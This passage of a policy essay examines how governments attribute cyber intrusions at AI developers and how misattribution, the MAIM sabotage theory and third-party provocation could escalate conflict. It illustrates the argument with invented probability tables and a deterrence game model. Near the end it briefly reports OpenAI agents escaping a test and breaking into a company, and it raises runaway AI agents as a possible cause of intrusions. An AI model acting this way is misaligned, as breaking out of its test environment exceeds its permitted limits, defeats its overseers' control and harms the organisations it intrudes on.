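Officials can identify the culprit correctly and still get a later judgement in the table wrong. Pre-positioning is especially hard to judge because espionage and sabotage look much the same until the damage begins. Lin (2012), in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, adds that an intruder who can send updates to a program can change what it does, so a program that copies files today may delete them tomorrow. Investigators who analyse the malware therefore learn what it could do when they found it, but not necessarily what its owner had planned.

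An intruder's choice of target can sometimes show whether it is spying or preparing sabotage. In February 2024 US agencies said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. They had high confidence that it was pre-positioning for sabotage, partly because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. A water company has few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want. This reasoning mostly fails at an AI developer, where almost every system holds something worth stealing. It might still work for the controls of a data centre's cooling or power supply, which would interest a saboteur far more than a spy.

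Officials can also mistake an old intrusion for a new one. Lin points out that a government is likely to scan its networks more intensively during a crisis, and that such scans often find programs that intruders planted long before. The discovery may make officials fear that an attack is imminent, even though nothing in the network has changed. Investigators can reduce this risk by establishing when the program arrived. A program installed two years ago was not a response to last week's crisis, although the intruder could still decide to use it now.

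The two governments may also disagree about when an attack starts. In one of Lin's scenarios, the victim thinks the attack starts when the program is planted, while the state that planted it thinks nothing hostile has happened until the program does damage.

The Gulf of Tonkin incident shows how an ambiguous report can lead to a real response, though it was not a cyber case. North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer on 2 August 1964, and two days later there were unclear signs of a second attack. President Lyndon Johnson used these signs to obtain the resolution that justified a wider war. In *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, Axelrod (2022) uses the episode to warn that people in a conflict tend to read ambiguous information as further hostility. The Americans were right about who carried out the first attack, and that attack made them readier to believe in the second.

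### Why AI may make sabotage easier to believe in

Governments spy on many foreign projects that they never try to damage. Some strategists expect advanced AI to be an exception. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could threaten the survival of its rivals. A state that built such an AI and lost control of it would threaten them too. The paper therefore predicts that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

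"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with espionage against a developer's staff, devices and internal messages. Next comes covert sabotage, such as degrading training runs or making chips fail more often, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The last rungs are physical attacks on the same sites and then wider hostilities. The paper calls for rivals to agree on what each rung means so that nobody misreads an action and escalates needlessly.

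A government that accepts this theory has a reason to expect sabotage even before it finds an intruder. When it does find one, it may see ordinary espionage as the start of an escalation. The ladder also places theft of model weights at the same level as covert sabotage, so if investigators mistook a criminal who copied weights for a rival state, that state would seem to have already moved beyond spying.

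The theory can also change how people interpret accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without programming errors, which gives a saboteur cover. For the same reason, engineers can't easily prove that a disappointing run was not sabotaged. ByteDance blamed an intern for its spoiled research runs. A developer with no suspect might connect a bad run with a recent intrusion in its logs, much as analysts in Illinois connected a login with a pump that failed five months later.

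MAIM is a prediction, however, and the historical support for it is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The example shows that leaders can consider a preventive attack on a rival's most important projects and still decide against it.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives reasons a government might not sabotage a rival's AI project. Cyberattacks may not stop the project, because the developer can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere, and an attack could provoke a dangerous response. They point out that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance in AI to the risk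 of nuclear war. If they are right, a government that finds a Chinese intruder at one of its AI developers has less reason to suspect planned sabotage than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

Another objection is that governments can't see a rival's AI progress clearly enough to know when to intervene. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude it was racing ahead when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Chips and data centres are visible but may be poor measures of progress. The Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in sudden jumps and at many separate laboratories.

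The uncertainty could encourage each side to strike first. If American officials think China believes the United States is close to superintelligence, they may expect an attack and try to preempt it. Chinese officials can reason the same way. Spying meant to reduce the uncertainty adds to the problem, because an agency that monitors a rival's progress can also steal the rival's methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to Hendrycks's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published that September in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states towards "early or miscalculated escalation". They blame the race to superintelligence for this, and argue that MAIM would make the race less dangerous because it includes inspections, talks about limits and an agreed escalation ladder. They also say most projections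 put months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

They are probably right that the danger would exist without their proposal, since a government can fear a rival's AI without a theory like MAIM. But the theory could make a mistake more likely if it led officials to expect sabotage before they had the inspections and talks meant to control it.

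Their answer on attribution covers only part of the problem. They write that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not it could identify the saboteur. That may be true of a state deciding whether to start a dangerous project, but a state that has already found an intruder still has to decide whom to respond to, which requires attributing the intrusion to someone.

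Elsewhere in the reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, early acts of escalation can serve as a message to a rival that it has crossed a line. A victim can understand such a message only if it knows who sent it. Officials who were expecting a warning from a rival might also mistake an unrelated intrusion for one, for example if a criminal or a stray AI agent broke into a developer's systems shortly after the developer began an ambitious training run.

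### How much depends on the intruder's purpose

In the earlier calculation, which used invented figures for an intrusion at an AI developer, the chance that a rival state was responsible was 0.67, or 0.94 after investigators found a second, independent trace. To estimate the danger of sabotage, officials also need the chance that the rival, if responsible, was preparing sabotage and not just spying. Suppose they put this at 0.10 in a calm period and 0.50 in a crisis, which are also invented figures. Multiplying the two chances gives the results below.

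| Chance of planned sabotage if the rival is responsible | With a 0.67 chance that the rival is responsible | With a 0.94 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (calm) | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 (crisis) | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Now suppose that the victim would lose 10 units from sabotage and 3 from acting to prevent it. If acting always works, the victim loses 3 whatever the rival had planned. If the victim waits, its expected loss is 10 multiplied by the chance of sabotage. Acting therefore has the lower expected loss when that chance is above 0.30.

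In the calm period, officials should wait even if they are certain that the rival is responsible, because the chance of sabotage would still be only 0.10. In the crisis, they should act whether the probability that the rival is responsible is 0.67 or 0.94. The extra work that raised this probability therefore doesn't change the decision in either period. The assumption about purpose does change the decision, and the victim's logs provide the least evidence for that figure.

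Purpose matters more here because officials' estimates of it can vary so much. But the calculation gives the two chances equal weight, so attribution can still be decisive. In the earlier example, the chance that the rival was responsible was 0.34 if investigators learned that criminals commonly used the tool they had found, as they did with ARTEX. Multiplying this by 0.50 gives 0.17, so officials should wait even in the crisis.

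A crisis can also be counted twice. In the earlier example, investigators doubled the rival's starting probability because of political tension, which raised the chance that the rival was responsible to 0.84. If officials then use the same tension to raise the chance of planned sabotage to 0.50, multiplying the two gives 0.42. The danger would appear to be six times the 0.07 calculated for the calm period, although investigators had found nothing new in the network. Tension may be a legitimate reason to adjust both estimates, but officials should know that they are relying on it twice.

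The threshold of 0.30 depends on what happens if the government is wrong. Suppose acting brings a loss of 3 if the rival was preparing sabotage but 6 if it was not, because an innocent rival retaliates. The threshold rises to about 0.46. In the crisis, the weaker attribution would no longer justify action, but the stronger one just would. A government could then attack because it had better evidence about who broke in, even though it was still guessing why. If acting always brought a loss of 3 but prevented only half of the expected damage, the threshold would be 0.60, and none of the results in the table would justify acting.

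Evidence about purpose could therefore be more useful than further evidence about the culprit. If investigators dated the intruder's program to two years before the crisis, officials might lower their estimate of the chance that the intruder was planning sabotage from 0.50 to 0.25. Even with the stronger attribution, the probability that the rival was planning sabotage would then be about 0.24, below the original threshold.

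### A third party that wants a conflict

Some governments or groups might benefit from a conflict between two rival states. Lin uses the term "catalytic escalation" for a conflict that a third party provokes. The third party attacks one state and makes the attack appear to come from the other. The victim retaliates against the state it blames, which sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. The third party could improve its odds by attacking both states, so that each blames the other.

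Lin expected an instigator to choose a period of tension, when leaders already think the worst of each other and are less likely to check an attribution carefully. He also thought deceiving both sides would be relatively easy, but the Olympic forgery suggests it is harder. Its makers fooled some researchers for a few days, but a provocation works only if the deception lasts until the victim's government responds. South Korea is not known to have retaliated against the North. An instigator would probably do better to work through the rival's own servers, as Turla worked through Iranian and Pakistani ones, because investigators would find no forged traces to expose.

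When a third party attacks both sides, it also creates evidence that can expose the deception. Each victim knows that it did not attack the other. If the two governments shared what they had found, they might notice that both intrusions began in the same month or used the same servers. But they would have to trust each other enough to compare evidence while each believed the other had attacked it.

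A state far behind in AI might have the strongest motive. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Such a country could also benefit if the United States and China damaged each other's projects. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried to bring this about.

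People and programs could have the same effect by accident. Lin warns that a government may mistake the work of patriotic hackers, private citizens who attack a foreign country on their own initiative, for an official operation. Investigators can no longer rule out such hackers just because an attack required skill. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic reported in September that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If someone had used those flaws against an American AI developer, investigators could easily have taken them as a sign that a state agency was responsible.

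An AI agent that escapes from a test could also start such a conflict. OpenAI's agents happened to break into an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese developer instead, investigators there might have correctly traced the intrusion to OpenAI but assumed that the US government had ordered it.

### A model of deterrence with uncertain culprits

Deterrence relies on a potential attacker expecting punishment. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) used game theory to work out what happens when the defender can't be sure whom to punish. Their model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and he decides whether to take it. The defender doesn't see his decision, only a signal that stands for everything she can learn about the incident, including the systems affected,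 the servers used and the style of the code. She then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and the authors give a real example of each. The false alarm was in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attack on its voter database that turned out to be a test commissioned by Michigan Democrats. Solar Sunrise was a misidentification, and Stuxnet was a detection failure, because the Iranians blamed their broken centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetent engineering or insider sabotage.

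Baliga and colleagues repeat an account of Solar Sunrise in which the United States attributed the intrusions to Iraq and sent a "strike team" to Abu Dhabi, but they don't explain what the team did there. The account sounds more definite than the version John Hamre gave at the time, though the model doesn't depend on it.

The defender's rule is simple. Retaliating against a guilty attacker brings her a benefit, *y*. Retaliating against an innocent one brings the same benefit but also a cost, which the authors set at 1. If β is the probability that a particular attacker is guilty, she retaliates against him when

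*y* > 1 − β

With a benefit of 0.25, she must be more than 75 per cent sure. She would therefore retaliate against the rival in the earlier example if her confidence were 0.94, but not if it were 0.67. Similarly, an attacker attacks if his gain is greater than the amount by which attacking raises his chance of being punished, multiplied by the harm the punishment does him, which is also 1.

If one attacker attacks more often, the defender becomes more likely to blame him for any incident and less likely to blame the others. The others then face less punishment and attack more often too, even if they have no connection to him. The paper argues that Russia could pass off its Olympics hack as North Korea's because North Korea already had a reputation for hacking. By this logic, a government that automatically suspects China of every intrusion at an AI developer would make intrusions safer for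 every other attacker.

The same logic suggests that if only one attacker can pose as others, he will tend to imitate a frequent attacker whose attacks are easy to detect, identify and copy. When the evidence points to a frequent attacker of this kind, the defender has good reason to believe it.

Better attribution doesn't always improve deterrence. Reducing false alarms helps, and so does detecting attacks that the defender can then attribute correctly. But the paper also gives an example in which more information makes matters worse. When the defender sees activity from North Korean servers, she is 50 per cent sure of an attack, which is just enough for her to consider retaliating. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time.

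The defender then learns that only North Koreans use a certain piece of code. Finding it makes her certain that North Korea attacked, but she finds it in only a quarter of attacks. When it is missing, she is more inclined than before to think the activity was a false alarm, so she retaliates less often, and North Korea responds by attacking a third of the time.

Detecting more attacks without being able to identify the attackers can also backfire. In another example, Iran becomes able to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of these attacks look Saudi. Iran can no longer be confident about either culprit and stops retaliating, so Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can. The model covers only the threat of punishment, however. Better intrusion detection also allows an AI developer to remove intruders, so the example doesn't show that a developer would be better off without it.

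Baliga and colleagues also consider a defender who can commit to a retaliation policy before any attack. In general, she should commit to retaliating more than she would otherwise want to, which leads all the attackers to attack less. But she may need to commit to retaliating less after especially ambiguous signals. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that focusing on China and Russia and hitting back hard after every cyberattack could tempt other adversaries to attack, punish the wrong party and start a catastrophic conflict.

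The model has important limits when applied to feared sabotage. The game ends once the defender retaliates, so a wrongly accused state can't respond and the conflict can't escalate. The defender is punishing an attack that may already have happened, while a government worried about sabotage would be trying to prevent one that may never come. That government would have to judge the purpose of an intrusion, which the defender in the model never has to do. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's attribution is. The authors think the effects would remain if attackers had only a rough idea, but intelligence agencies work hard to deny them even that.

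### How often cyber operations escalate

The evidence is more reassuring than these scenarios. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider reported survey experiments in which Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with similar effects. Wargames have generally produced similar results. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Lonergan and Lonergan found that cyber operations between states have rarely led to more serious conflict. These operations often have limited effects, and a government that discovers one in secret can respond in secret or not at all.

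This evidence has weaknesses. People answering a survey don't bear a president's responsibilities, and wargame players know that nobody will die. The historical record is better evidence, but it covers operations that governments considered tolerable and contains no known case of one state wrecking another's leading AI project.

Stuxnet may be the closest parallel, because it damaged a programme that Iran considered vital. Iran did not start a war over it, which supports the view that states can absorb even destructive sabotage. But sabotage delayed the programme without removing the reason for attacking it, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

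*Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) explains how a conventional war between nuclear-armed states could escalate without either side wanting it to. One state might wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under cyberattack because it mistook espionage for an attack, because malware spread further than intended, or because it blamed its opponent for a third party's operation. It might then feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. This account is consistent with the historical studies, which show that escalation has been rare so far, because the conditions Acton describes have also been rare.

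*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that it is more useful to ask how cyber capabilities lead to escalation under particular geopolitical conditions than whether they do so in general. The mechanisms it describes include "Pressure Release" and "Spark". An article in War on the Rocks divides researchers into "worriers" and "doubters" and says the worriers' best arguments concern the structure of cyberspace and the possibility that the future will be far more dangerous than the past.

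AI projects could belong to that more dangerous future for two reasons. First, a government may believe it has only a short time to act. If it thinks a rival will soon have a permanent advantage, it can't wait and respond later, as it usually could. Second, a first strike might achieve more against an AI project. Lin argued that there was little to gain from a pre-emptive cyberattack because it could do little to destroy an enemy's ability to launch cyberattacks. But an AI project depends on large data centres, power supplies and scarce chips, and damaging these might gain the attacker valuable time.

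There are also reasons to expect restraint. A developer can keep copies of its models and restart an interrupted run, so sabotage may delay a project by weeks rather than end it. Governments may doubt that a rival is close to a decisive advantage. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States, and did not foresee a sudden jump. As long as officials hold this view, the historical record is probably a better guide to an intrusion at an AI developer than the theory of preventive sabotage. The record would be much less useful if a government believed that its rival was months away from an irreversible lead.

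### How Washington and Beijing dispute attributions

A warning to a rival can prevent escalation only if the rival takes the accusation seriously. Beijing routinely denies the cyber operations that Western governments and researchers attribute to it, and in the Volt Typhoon case it also accused Washington of making the story up. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published several reports making this accusation in 2024. The first linked the evidence to a ransomware gang, and a later one cited a leaked CIA tool that can put foreign-language text into malware.

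Such tools are a reason not to rely on language strings, but their existence doesn't show that anyone used one in this case. The American conclusion also rested on the group's targets and methods. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. The Americans present took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning about US support for Taiwan. If they understood correctly, Beijing was denying the operation in public while using it in private to send a message. Outsiders have no transcript to check this against.

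Chinese state media also blamed the United States for the floods of traffic against DeepSeek. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said were NSA agents and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games. Each government denies operations that the other attributes to it, so officials on both sides can dismiss a new accusation as more of the same.

AI companies are becoming part of the dispute. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities. Martin reports that Chen saw such capabilities as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure but did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. Still, if investigators in China find traces of one of these models after an intrusion, their superiors already have a reason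 to suspect the United States. But anyone with access to the model could have left the traces, including the students in Hunan if they had got hold of it.

Later in September, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Whether either government could use it to ask about an intrusion depends on what they agree to treat as an incident. An AI agent that escaped from a test would seem to qualify, but a suspected intelligence operation is a much less natural subject. The government asking would have to reveal some of what it knew, and a guilty government would deny responsibility.

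A government that suspects a rival could send it a list of internet addresses and times and ask whether any company in its country had an AI agent running there. This might work better than asking whether the rival's intelligence service broke into a developer, which invites a denial. An honest recipient could check the list without discussing its spies. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case in much the same way, by comparing credentials and server names. The answer would be less useful if the recipient was hiding something, since it could invent a runaway agent to explain an operation it had ordered.

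The channel would also have to work during a crisis, and the record of an earlier one is discouraging. According to Axelrod, the United States and China agreed in 2008 to set up a hotline between their defence ministries. China apparently cut it off twice, for long periods, to protest against American actions, and in August 2017 the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff was still asking for a link available around the clock.
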